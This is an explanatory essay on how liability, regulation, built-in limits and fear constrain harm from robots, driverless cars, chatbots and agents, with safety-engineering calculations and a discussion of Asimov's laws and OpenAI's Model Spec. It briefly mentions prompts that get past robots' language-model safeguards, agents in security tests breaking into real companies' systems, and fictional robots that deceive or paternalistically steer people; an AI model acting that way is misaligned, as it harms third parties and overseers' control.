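# Liability, regulation, design and fear as limits on the harm human-like machines can do

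## Human-like machines, the harms they can do, and what makes a constraint binding

Human-like machines are machines that do what a person would otherwise do in human society, whether with a body, by talking, or by making decisions that a person has handed over to them. They include factory robots that carry boxes, driverless cars, chatbots that people treat as friends, and AI programs that run errands on a computer. Any of these can injure people, mislead them, or act against their owners' wishes. Liability law, product regulation, limits built into the machine, and the fear that machines will rebel may each reduce the harm. How much people talk about each of these limits doesn't show how well it works, and its effect may differ from one machine to the next.

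This definition goes by the role a machine takes, whereas engineers usually go by its construction. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft list of terms from the international standards body, defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with powered joints and some autonomy, which moves about, handles things or positions them. It defines a humanoid robot as a robot with a body, head and limbs, "looking and moving like a human". *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the body plan: a torso, a head that carries sensors, two arms that can work together, two legs, and hands. It does not require a realistic face. These definitions suit people who design robots, but they are too narrow for a study of harm. They exclude driverless cars, which do not look human, and chatbots, which have no moving parts and so are not robots.

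Lawyers find the role more useful. The legal scholar Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, describes a "substitution effect" in which people substitute robots and AI programs for humans, but only in certain ways and for certain purposes, so the machine becomes a "special-purpose" human being. A robot soldier, for example, does the fighting but has no family at home. Balkin does not sharply distinguish robots from software, partly because a program that speaks can seem as alive as a machine that moves. The idea predates the technology. Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots*, an article on Ryan Calo's study of American court cases, mentions jurors who had to compare two dictionary definitions of a robot. One, from a 1958 Webster, covered any automatic device that "performs functions ordinarily ascribed to human beings".

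A dishwasher is an awkward test for any definition of this kind because it does work a person would otherwise do. The words "in human society" exclude it, although the 1958 wording seems to include it. A dishwasher works on plates inside a closed box and does not move among people, talk to them or decide anything on anyone's behalf.

A welding arm bolted to a factory floor falls outside the category for the same reason, though less clearly. It does a welder's job, and ISO would class it as an industrial robot, but it stands in a workcell, a fenced or sensor-guarded area that keeps people away, so it doesn't work among other people as a welder would. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) classifies machines by how deeply they enter human life and puts robot arms among the "confined actors" on similar grounds. If the factory takes the fence down and people start to work beside the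 arm, it becomes a human-like machine even though its parts are unchanged.

The driverless car easily passes the test because it takes the driver's place among pedestrians and other drivers, who have to guess what it will do next. A chatbot passes when it holds a conversation that a friend, an adviser or a clerk would otherwise hold.

The boundary of the category is therefore vague, and a machine can cross it after being sold. Ning and Ding give the example of a home robot that an old person buys for cleaning and that becomes their main companion, with no technical change. Cofone (2018), in *Servers and Waiters*, argues more generally that robots and AI agents lie on a continuum between tools and people, and that the law goes wrong when it forces them to one end. Defining the category by role has a real drawback, since nobody can classify a machine from its design alone, but this seems acceptable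 because the harm also depends on the role. Appearance still matters because, as Liu and colleagues note, a human-like shape and way of moving lead people to credit a machine with understanding and social skill that it may lack. A parent who assumes that a humanoid will notice a toddler may stop watching the toddler.

### Five machines and their typical harms

Five machines cover most of the ground, because they differ in whom they can hurt and how.

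A two-legged factory robot carries and sorts parts near workers. It typically harms people by striking or crushing them with an arm, or by falling on them. The risk of falling comes from the legs, since cutting the power stops an ordinary robot arm but topples a robot that has to balance. The people at risk are mostly employees, whom the employer can train and keep at a distance.

A humanoid robot in a home has much the same body but far less orderly surroundings, with children, frail people, pets and stairs. Ning and Ding report that the company 1X began shipping its NEO home humanoid in January 2026. Impacts and falls are again the obvious danger, but a home robot can also misjudge a situation. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the risks from AI systems with bodies, gives the hypothetical example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table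 because it fails to predict what will happen. A home robot can also do harm without touching anyone. Ning and Ding cite research in which people grew attached to social robots within weeks and suffered measurable distress when the robots were taken away.

A driverless car does damage by colliding, and it is far heavier and faster than either humanoid. Many of the people it can hit never bought it, rode in it or agreed to share the road with it.

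A companion chatbot is a conversational program that users treat as a friend, partner or confidant. People worry most that users will become dependent on it or, at worst, harm themselves, and families have gone to court over self-harm. With these chatbots, words alone can lead to bodily injury. Balkin warns against sorting machines too neatly by the kind of injury they cause, because physical, emotional and financial harm all arise from a machine running a program and interacting with people, whether or not it has limbs.

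An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on computers with little supervision. When it causes harm, it typically damages the systems of strangers, who may have had no dealings with anyone involved. It may delete their data, break into their networks or spend money that is not its owner's. An agent is also the most likely of the five to cause harm too large to compensate, either because the damage exceeds everything the responsible company owns or because so many people die that no payment could make up for it. A car usually causes one crash at a time, but an agent that brings down a hospital network or a power grid can hurt thousands of people in an afternoon.

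Perlo and colleagues list more harms, including surveillance, lost jobs and the concentration of economic and political power. These may be larger than all the others. But the four constraints mostly address machines that injure, mislead or disobey, and a machine can put people out of work while doing exactly what its maker and owner intended.

### Four constraints, sorted

Liability law makes the people responsible for a machine pay for the harm it has done. Product regulation sets requirements that a machine must meet before its maker may sell it. Built-in limits, from weak motors to refusals that developers train into a chatbot, narrow what the machine can or will do. Fear of machine rebellion, roughly the fear that machines will knowingly defy their operators and resist correction, may hold back the people who build them, buy them and write laws about them.

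We can compare liability, regulation, design and fear by asking whether each acts before or after the harm, and whether it acts on the maker or the machine.

| Constraint | Before or after the harm | On the maker or on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Liability law | After, though the threat of it can work before | Maker, and often the operator |
| Product regulation | Mostly before, at the point of sale; recalls come after | Maker |
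| Built-in limits | Before, at the moment of action | Machine |
| Fear of rebellion | Before, sometimes before the machine exists | Maker, also through buyers and lawmakers |

The legal scholar Lessig argues in *The Constitution of Code* that the timing of a constraint matters. Law and social norms threaten punishment afterwards, so a person can choose to disobey and take the consequences. Physical nature constrains people directly, as when a brick wall blocks their view, and Lessig argued that computer code does the same. A speed cap in a robot's controller is this kind of constraint, and it holds even when nobody at the company is thinking about lawsuits. Liability, by contrast, works only if the maker foresees the claim, cares about it and has the money to pay. Some built-in limits can be bypassed, however. Perlo and colleagues describe robots that inherit the weaknesses of their language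 models, so an attacker with the right prompt can get past the safeguards.

Of the four constraints in the table, only design acts directly on the machine. The other three work by influencing people's decisions about what to build, sell or switch on. Lessig calls this indirect regulation, and gives the example of an American statute of 1994, the Digital Telephony Act, which required telephone companies to choose a network design that the police could tap. The law acted on the companies, and the design they chose then affected everybody's calls. Similarly, a limit inside a robot often results from another constraint. The number in the software may come from an engineer's judgement, a standard or a lawyer's memo, and to find out what constrains the machine, we need to know which of these it came from.

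### What it means for a constraint to bind

The idea of a binding constraint comes from optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best value of some quantity within given limits. In Boyd and Vandenberghe's standard treatment, *Convex Optimization*, each limit has a number called its multiplier. If p* is the lowest achievable value of the quantity being minimised, and uᵢ is the amount by which limit i loosens, then the multiplier is λᵢ = −∂p*/∂uᵢ (where p* changes smoothly). This is the rate at which the best result improves as the limit loosens. Complementary slackness is the rule that a limit the best solution does not reach has a multiplier of zero, so loosening it slightly does not improve the result.

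A constraint on a machine is binding if relaxing it, with everything else fixed, would change what the machine does and so the harm it causes. A constraint is slack if it currently changes nothing because another one stops the machine first.

Suppose a robot's motors allow a speed of 2 metres per second, a safety standard allows 1, and the maker's lawyers, worried about claims, allow 0.7. Suppose too that customers would like the robot to go as fast as possible. Its top speed v is then

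v = min(2, 1, 0.7) = 0.7 m/s.

Only the lawyers' cap binds. Removing the standard or fitting stronger motors would leave the robot's speed at 0.7. Removing the lawyers' cap would raise it, but only to 1, where the standard would bind. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so that increase would roughly double the energy the robot brings to a collision.

If the job needs only 0.5 metres per second, none of the three caps binds, and the robot is slow because customers don't want it faster. A machine that does little harm therefore doesn't prove that any constraint is working. Which constraint binds also depends on the harm. A speed cap may well determine how hard a home robot hits someone, but it doesn't affect how attached the owner becomes.

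"Binding" in this sense is easily confused with being legally in force, important or widely discussed. Lawyers call a rule binding when people must obey it, and the standard in the example could be binding in that sense, with fines behind it, yet have no effect on the robot's speed. A slack constraint can also be important as a reserve. The standard is slack today, but if the maker went bankrupt and stopped caring about lawsuits, the standard would keep the robot at 1 metre per second instead of 2. Fear of rebellion is widely discussed in films and newspapers, but the amount of discussion doesn't show whether that fear has changed the design of any machine.

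In *Growth Diagnostics*, the economists Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) used the idea of a binding constraint to decide which reforms a poor country should try first. They warned that the largest distortion in an economy may not be the one that most limits its growth. For example, very high taxes on foreign borrowing may do almost no damage in a country where few firms want to invest. Similarly, the strictest rule on robots may not be the one that most limits the harm they do.

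### Where the test runs into trouble

The speed example assumes that the three caps are independent, and in practice they may not be. A court can take a published standard as evidence of the care that a reasonable maker would have shown. Lawyers know this, and may choose their own cap by starting from the standard and subtracting a margin. Suppose they always allow 70% of it. With the standard at S, the top speed becomes

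v = min(2, S, 0.7 × S).

At S = 1 this gives 0.7, as before. But if the standards body raises S to 1.2, the robot speeds up to 0.84. So the standard was setting the speed through the lawyers' limit, even though it looked slack. The effect of abolishing the standard would be harder to predict. The lawyers might allow a higher speed because no document would class 1.5 metres per second as careless any more, or a lower one because they could no longer tell a jury that the robot met the standard.

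The definition therefore depends heavily on the phrase "with everything else fixed". Hausmann and colleagues face the same difficulty. In their model, relaxing one constraint has a direct effect and an indirect effect through all the other distortions in the economy, and the indirect effect can cancel or even reverse the direct one. Cutting a tariff on parts, for instance, can leave a country worse off if a tariff on the finished goods stays in place, because the cut draws more resources into an industry that was already too big. They advise targeting the constraints with large direct effects, since the indirect effects are nearly impossible to work out in advance. That shortcut is riskier with machines, because the same few people at a company weigh liability, regulation and fear together, so the indirect effects may be as large as the direct ones. It is safer to ask the question twice,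 once with the other constraints held fixed and once with time for them to react, and to report both answers where they differ.

Ties cause a different problem. If the standard and the lawyers both allow at most 0.7, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both count as slack under the test, even though removing both lets the robot run at 2. When several constraints are close together, relaxing them one at a time understates their joint effect.

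Researchers usually can't abolish a rule to see what happens, so the evidence has to be indirect. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, list four signs that a constraint binds, which they use to judge whether a shortage of skills is holding a country back. The signs are that people pay a high price for the scarce resource, growth picks up when the shortage eases, firms make an effort to get around the shortage, and the businesses that thrive are those that need little of the resource.

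All four signs carry over to machines. If a rule about robots near people binds, we would expect makers to spend heavily to meet it, and injuries or robot speeds to shift when the rule changes. We would also expect some makers to redesign or relabel their products to escape it. Fenced robots, which hardly need to satisfy the rule, would be common, and unfenced ones rare. None of these signs is conclusive. Unfenced robots, for example, may also be rare because they do not yet work very well. Santos and Hani likewise caution that a shortage of skills binds only if skills are scarcer than the other things growth needs, so diagnosing one constraint requires looking at the rest.

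## Limits built into the body: force, speed, distance and stopping

Engineers make a robot safe near people by limiting how hard it can hit them, keeping it far enough away to stop in time, and making sure it stops. They developed these methods on robot arms bolted to the floor. The methods suit a humanoid's arms fairly well but not its legs, which have to keep it balanced.

### Limiting force

In 2016 ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification on how industrial robots can share a space with people. One of its four methods, power and force limiting, allows the robot to bump into a person, but only gently enough to stay under a limit for the part of the body it hits. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers, prints the limits that ISO adopted.

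A robot's contact with a person is limited in both pressure and force. The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 points of the body in 100 adults until it began to hurt. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three in four of the volunteers would have begun to feel pain at that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to keep any injury below the lowest grade of a standard injury scale. Except on the head and face, the robot may exert twice as much force in a brief knock, where the person can recoil, as it may on someone it has clamped.

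A robot's controller needs a speed, so engineers have to convert these forces. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the derivation. Treat the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k. When the spring is at its most compressed, both masses move at the same speed, and the kinetic energy they have lost is in the spring:

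½ μ v² = F² / 2k, where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).

Setting F to the limit for that body part gives the highest safe speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μk).

Under ISO's rule, the robot's mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the whole load, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load counts as 12 kg. The table applies the formula to this arm, using the specification's stiffnesses and body masses as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023).

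| Body region | Force limit, clamped (N) | Force limit, brief knock (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Body mass (kg) | Top speed, brief knock (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.13 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 0.19 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.58 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 10 | 40 | 0.72 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 440 | 50 | 75 | 0.61 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 |

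An arm that might hit a face can move at only 13 centimetres per second, which is too slow for most work. DGUV therefore advises engineers to lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot reach anyone's head. This is feasible for an arm at a bench but much harder for a humanoid in a home, whose hands move at the height of a child's face.

A heavier robot must move more slowly. As the robot's mass m_R grows, the speed limit for the chest falls towards 0.28 m/s, and it is lower still if the person is pinned against a wall and cannot recoil. Engineers thus have a strong reason to build light arms, or to make heavy ones behave as if they were light. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed a controller that makes a heavy arm yield to a push as a lighter one would, so that it can work faster within the same force limit.

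These speeds are less precise than they look. Zanella and colleagues point out that where pressure sets the limit, doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed, and designers often don't know the contact area. ISO's rule for the robot's mass is usually too cautious, but in some postures it understates the mass and so permits too high a speed. The danger also depends on what the robot is holding. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked at a 2016 conference whether a "wimpy" robot is acceptable if its job is to handle a knife.

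Under the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, engineers can design and validate only a whole application as collaborative, meaning the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings. This change addresses the danger of a robot holding a tool such as a knife. Zanella and colleagues note that the contact limits went into the new standard unchanged, as an annex to its second part. These limits apply to industrial robots. CSA Group's *ISO/TS 15066:2016* (2016) describes the principles as ones that may be useful for other robots, but nobody measured the pain thresholds of toddlers or frail old people, whom a home humanoid would be most likely to hurt.

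### Keeping a distance and stopping

Another of ISO's methods is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track the people nearby and the robot slows down or stops as they approach. This can make the robot more productive as well as safer. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that integrators typically set a robot's speed for the worst collision that could happen at its workplace, but that a robot that detects when nobody is close can run faster for much of the day.

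The safe distance between a person and a robot must allow for how far both move before the robot stops. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* gives it as the sum of the distance the person walks, the distance the robot travels while its system reacts, its braking distance, a margin for an outstretched arm, and the uncertainty in both positions. This distance changes as their speeds change.

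A light curtain, a row of beams that trips when someone breaks one, stands in a fixed place, and a simpler formula from the standard ISO 13855 applies:

S = K · T + C.

Here S is the minimum distance between the curtain and the danger. K is walking speed, which the standard sets at 1,600 mm/s. T is the time from when the beam is broken to when the machine stops. C allows for how far a hand can reach through the curtain before it is detected, and equals 8(d − 14) mm for a curtain that detects objects d mm thick. With d = 30, C is 128 mm.

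For an arm that stops in 0.3 seconds, K · T is 480 mm, or about half a metre. That stopping time is realistic, since Universal Robots (2018) gives a maximum of about 0.3 seconds for its smallest arm at the time and 0.4 seconds for two larger ones.

The stopping time depends on the kind of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises the three categories defined in IEC 60204-1, an electrical safety standard. In a category 0 stop, the system cuts the power at once. In category 1, it brings the robot to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. In category 2, it halts the robot and leaves the power on.

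A category 1 stop is gentler and often quicker, but category 0 makes an arm trustworthy because it works even when the controller has failed. According to Universal Robots' worst-case figures, if the monitoring of every joint failed at the same moment, the system would still cut the power after 524 milliseconds and the arm would stop moving within 1.25 seconds.

### When cutting the power is the hazard

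The usual machine safety standards assume that a machine is safe when it is off. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), by Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, which makes industrial safety controllers, argues that this assumption fails for walking robots. A machine is fail-passive if it stays in a safe state without power or computation. A walking robot falls if someone cuts its power, and the fall can injure people. To be safe, it must stand still and keep its balance, which it can do only while its motors, sensors and balancing software all work. Engineers therefore can't use the stop to protect people from a software failure, because the stop needs the software. The paper calls this the fail-passive gap.

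To find exactly where the gap lies, they built a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres for a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, and surrounded it with conventional safety equipment. The robot walks between two stations along a conveyor, picking up and putting down a one-inch cube. The conveyor fences off most of the cell, and a light curtain guards the open side. When someone breaks a beam or presses the emergency button, a safety controller sends a stop signal by radio to a program on the robot's computer, which commands the balancing software to halt and stand. The robot stays halted until a person resets the system.

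Safety engineers divide such a chain into detection, evaluation and reaction, and estimate how often each part will fail dangerously. For comparison, Ding and colleagues use a Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machinery:

| Part of the chain | Ordinary machine, dangerous failures per hour | G1 cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.91 × 10⁻⁹ | Can be calculated by the same methods |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Can be calculated by the same methods |
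| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | No figure |
| Whole chain | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | No figure |

The ordinary machine's whole safety chain has a calculated rate of one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or 15,500 years, which earns the highest grade in the standard. The reaction part of that chain is two contactors, heavy-duty switches that cut the power, and engineers can calculate their failure rate from data on switch wear. In the humanoid's cell, a radio link, an ordinary Linux computer and the manufacturer's proprietary balancing program replace the contactors. Nobody has established a failure rate for that combination, so there is no established rate for the whole chain, however reliable the light curtain is.

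The robot may still stop well even though the figure is missing. Ding and colleagues cut its communications three times in each of four ways: switching off the radio access point, disconnecting the antenna, unplugging the access point's cable and stopping the safety controller. In all twelve trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and did not fall.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. A robot that fell in one stop out of five would still get through twelve trials without falling about 7% of the time. The balancing software also ran normally during the trials, while the gap is about what happens when that software fails. Testing alone could hardly establish a rate near 10⁻⁸ per hour, because that would take more than a hundred million robot-hours.

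Legs also make stopping harder. If the stop signal arrives while both feet are on the ground, the robot can slow down quickly, but in mid-step it usually has to put its foot down in the right place before it can stand still, which sets a minimum stopping time. A faster stop is generally better for a robot arm, but braking a biped too hard can tip it over and may cause the injury the stop was meant to prevent. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's halt to a category 1 stop, but leave the classification open because they have not verified whether, or when, the power goes off.

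One way around the gap is to keep people out of a falling robot's reach. Agility Robotics has kept its Digit humanoid behind a fence, apart from workers. If the fence is far enough away, cutting the power may wreck the robot but should injure nobody. Another way is to replace the legs with a wide wheeled base, which lets a humanoid stay upright with the power off but prevents it from climbing stairs. The gap is therefore a problem specifically for two-legged robots that share space with people, which is how many companies intend to use them.

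### How much room a humanoid needs

In the Siemens cell the mechanical stop took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds. Detection, computation and radio transmission add about 0.1, giving a worst-case T of about 1.1 seconds. Then

S = 1,600 × 1.1 = 1,760 mm,

or about 1.8 metres, before adding C or the robot's own approach. The arm needed about half a metre, or 0.65 if we allow it the same time for sensing and signalling.

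The humanoid's distance is longer than the 1.5-metre short side of its cell, so a curtain along the long side would have to stand outside the cell even when the robot was against the far edge. The robot can also walk towards the curtain. At an illustrative 0.5 m/s, it would cover another 0.55 metres in 1.1 seconds, bringing the total to about 2.4 metres with C at 128 mm. Ding and colleagues limit this by fixing the points the robot walks between and capping its speed.

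The figure of 1.1 seconds assumes that the radio link works. If the link fails, the system may take up to 192 milliseconds to detect the loss, which raises T to nearly 1.3 seconds and K · T to about 2 metres. The slowest of the twelve trials also took 1.3 seconds.

All this takes up floor space. A circle with a radius of 1.76 metres covers about thirteen times the area of one with a radius of 0.48 metres. A factory owner who has to reserve that much floor for each robot may well prefer an arm or a robot on wheels.

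### Size and falling

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Brooks (2025) advises staying at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot. Some years earlier, he was too close to a Digit robot when it fell, and he has not gone near a walking one since. He thinks half-size humanoids, which feel safe to stand beside, give people a false sense of security.

His main reason is how energy scales with size. If every length of a robot grows by a factor s, its mass grows by s³, and he estimates that the energy its motors need grows at least as much. A robot 50% taller needs about 3.4 times the energy, and one twice as tall needs 8 times. Present humanoids keep their balance by driving a lot of energy into stiff legs whenever they stumble. The legs push that energy into the ground if the robot recovers, but if it falls, they may swing rapidly and hit anyone in the way.

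The energy of the fall itself grows faster still, because a taller robot also falls further. It is roughly E = mgh, where h is the height of the centre of mass, so if all proportions stay the same it grows as s⁴. The G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs about 35 kg. If its centre of mass is halfway up, a fall releases about

35 × 9.8 × 0.65 ≈ 220 joules.

Scaled up to 1.75 metres, the same robot would weigh about 85 kg and release about 730 joules. Designers can save weight as they scale up, but a 70 kg robot of that height would still release 600 joules.

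By comparison, the contact limit for a brief knock to the chest corresponds to 280² / (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules stored in the flesh. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because someone struck by a toppling robot absorbs only part of its energy and may be able to step aside. A child lying underneath it would absorb much more. Still, the G1's fall has more than a hundred times that energy, which suggests that small humanoids, though safer than large ones, aren't really safe to stand beside either.

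Brooks's 3 metres seems a sensible distance, though he does not derive it from a formula. A 1.75-metre robot that falls straight towards someone reaches about 1.75 metres, which leaves just over a metre for a stumble or a flailing leg.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict whether a robot can stop safely from its current state. They call a state stoppable if an emergency routine would, with at least a chosen probability, bring the robot to a stable stance without a fall, a collision or an overstretched joint. The network estimates this probability continuously and can trigger the stop before the robot reaches a state from which it can no longer stop safely.

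Testing this on real robots would break many of them. Sun and colleagues instead recorded a G1 as it fetched an object from a conveyor cart, replayed moments from the recording in a simulator, and triggered the emergency routine there to see what happened. Most moments are easy for the network to judge, so they sampled more heavily where it had been making mistakes. With similar amounts of data, this raised the share of unsafe states the network caught in simulation from 78% to 88%.

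On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor caught 94.1% of the unsafe states but wrongly flagged 30.0% of the safe ones. Engineers can reduce either error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other. In simulation, one setting caught 99.4% of unsafe states and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones, while another caught 81.5% and wrongly flagged 1.1%. A robot on the first setting would often stop unnecessarily, and its owner would be tempted to change the setting.

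The monitor also works less well when conditions differ from its training. When Sun and colleagues raised the simulated floor's friction above the training level, the share of unsafe states it caught fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot's feet stuck and it tripped in ways the network had not learned.

Sun and colleagues argue that a detection rate above 99% meets the requirements of SIL 2, the second of four levels of reliability in functional safety. This seems too strong, because the rate measures a network's performance on simulated states and is little guide to how often the sensors, computer and emergency routine will fail together in a factory. The Siemens study is more cautious, although three of its four authors also worked on the monitor. Ding and colleagues accept that such a monitor can reduce the risk, but not that it supplies the failure rate a certifier needs.

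### Is the body the binding constraint?

The speed cap often does slow a force-limited arm working beside people. The motors could move the arm faster and customers would like them to, but a faster arm would hit harder. Efforts like Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's to get more speed out of the same force limit are what we would expect if the limit were restricting users. The limit operates through the robot's body, but a standard largely determines its value, since the number in the controller comes from ISO's table.

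Limiting the force of a two-legged robot's arms does little to protect people from 35 kg falling over, so distance is their main protection from a fall. If a factory removed the fence or light curtain and changed nothing else, workers would come within reach and some would probably get hurt, which makes separation a binding constraint. The robot has to stay away from people because it has no safe state that survives a power cut. The claim that the body is the binding constraint is therefore partly right, in that the body limits where the robot can work. But the energy of a fall is evidence that the body doesn't make the robot harmless.

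A rival view is that this engineering doesn't matter much yet, and that today's humanoids do little harm mainly because they are weak, slow and few. The G1 in the Siemens cell, for example, was moving a one-inch cube. Few people spend their days within reach of a walking robot, and removing every light curtain around a humanoid would hardly change the world's injury statistics.

As a description of the total harm at present, this is plausible. It doesn't show that any particular robot is safe to stand beside, and it is a poor guide to the next few years. The harm from falls in a year is roughly

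robots × hours each spends near people × falls per hour × harm per fall.

Progress should reduce the third term, perhaps by a lot, but it will probably increase the others. Suppose robots fall a tenth as often, spend a hundred times as many total hours near people, and do three times as much harm per fall because they are bigger. The total harm would then be thirty times higher. These numbers are invented, but only a very large improvement in balance would offset the growth that robot companies hope for. Better balance may also encourage people to stand closer.

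Weakness also differs from a speed cap in that usually nobody is trying to preserve it. Some makers keep their robots weak on purpose, partly to reassure the public, but most of the industry is working to make humanoids stronger, faster and cheaper. As it succeeds, force limits, separation distances and emergency stops that don't constrain robots today will begin to do so. These safeguards are well tested on arms and wheeled robots, but a two-legged robot's emergency stop still depends on balancing software whose failure rate nobody knows.

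## Rules built into the machine's choices

A force limit works the same way whatever the robot is trying to do. Designers can also try to control what a machine chooses to do, by giving it rules to follow when it decides. The best-known rules of this kind come from fiction. The writer Isaac Asimov stated three laws of robotics in "Runaround", a short story of 1942:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
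2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats Asimov's robot stories as thought experiments about a design. Asimov wanted rules that would reliably control a fairly autonomous machine, but Clarke concludes that the stories, taken together, show that no set of rules can do this.

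### A robot that runs in circles

In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. Speedy doesn't come back, and they find it running in a wide circle around the selenium pool. Something near the pool could destroy the robot, so the Third Law makes it retreat while the order makes it approach.

The deadlock arises because the laws inside Asimov's robots have strengths as well as ranks. As written, the Second Law outranks the Third, so Speedy should go to the pool whatever the danger. But one of the engineers gave the order casually, which made it weak, and the makers had strengthened the Third Law because Speedy was expensive.

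To see how this works, suppose the order pulls with a constant strength of 4 and the danger pushes back with a strength of 400/d², where d is the distance from the pool in metres. The two are equal when

400/d² = 4, so d = 10.

The robot approaches until the danger outweighs the order, then retreats, so it stays about 10 metres away. A firmer order with a strength of 16 would only reduce that distance to 5 metres. In the story, one of the engineers breaks the deadlock by walking out into the deadly heat. Speedy comes to rescue him because the First Law is far stronger than the other two.

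Strict ranking would avoid the circle, but then even a trivial order would outweigh any danger to the robot, and a child could order it off a roof. Ties can also occur within a single law, as when two people give contradictory orders or two people are in equal danger and the robot can save only one. Clarke suggests programming the robot to notice a tie and choose arbitrarily. That seems easy, so deadlock is probably a smaller problem than it appears in the story.

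### What the laws leave open

The words are harder to define. Asimov's laws do not define "harm", and in one story a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm and so tells people what they want to hear. The meaning of "human" is also unclear. Clarke quotes a later novel in which a robot realises that the laws might be "whatever those who design robots define them to be". If a maker taught a robot to recognise humans by their accent, the robot could injure foreigners without breaking the First Law.

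The duty not to allow harm through inaction has no natural limit, because somebody is always at some risk. In another story, robots keep "rescuing" workers who have to spend short periods in fairly harmless radiation, so officials obtain robots without this duty. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing that it was fast enough to catch the weight, and then let it fall because no rule would require the robot to act. Asimov later extended the duty by adding a "zeroth" law that protects humanity as a whole. Clarke points out that this makes the robots paternalistic. They believe they know best what humanity needs and begin to steer people, who lose control without any violence.

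A robot can also follow a rule only as far as it understands its situation. Clarke describes a story in which someone tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and tells another robot to serve it. The milk is poisoned, but neither robot knows it is taking part in a murder. Machines perceive far more now than in 1993, but better perception doesn't help much when a person deliberately splits a harmful task into parts that look harmless.

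Asimov's laws made the robot responsible for safety. Robin Murphy and David Woods, who study how people and machines work together, objected in 2009 that a robot is legally a product, so after an accident people look for whoever built it, set it up or failed to supervise it. They proposed three replacement laws. Under the first, nobody may deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Under the second, a robot must respond to people according to their roles, so it might obey its operator, politely decline a stranger's order and ignore a hacker. Under the third, a robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly and without breaking the other two laws.

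These laws are more practical than Asimov's because engineers can act on them, for example by fitting recorders and deciding in advance how the robot will behave if it loses its radio signal. But the first law relies on standards that other people write. If there is no good standard for a walking robot in a kitchen, the law adds little.

### Written specifications for AI models

The nearest thing to Asimov's laws today is the behaviour specification, a document describing how a company wants its AI models to behave. OpenAI first published its own, the Model Spec, in 2024. It centres on a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules outrank the instructions of developers who build products on the model, and developers' instructions generally outrank those of users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from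 defaults, which they can. For example, a hard rule applies when a user asks for help making a bomb, while a user who asks the model to make fun of them normally overrides a default against abuse.

This structure avoids several faults in Asimov's laws. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions, so they create no unlimited duty to prevent harm. The chain of command ranks people by role, much as Murphy and Woods recommended, whereas Asimov's Second Law lets any passer-by override an owner's order. OpenAI also in effect rejects the zeroth law, because it regards benefiting humanity as the company's goal and does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

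On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's own actions. This duty is much narrower than the First Law, which also covers any harm a robot might have prevented.

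Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. One addition is that a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. This covers a model that splits up a forbidden task itself, but not the poisoned milk case, in which a person splits it up. Another addition is that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. Agents in security tests broke into real companies' systems during 2026, which showed the need for this rule.

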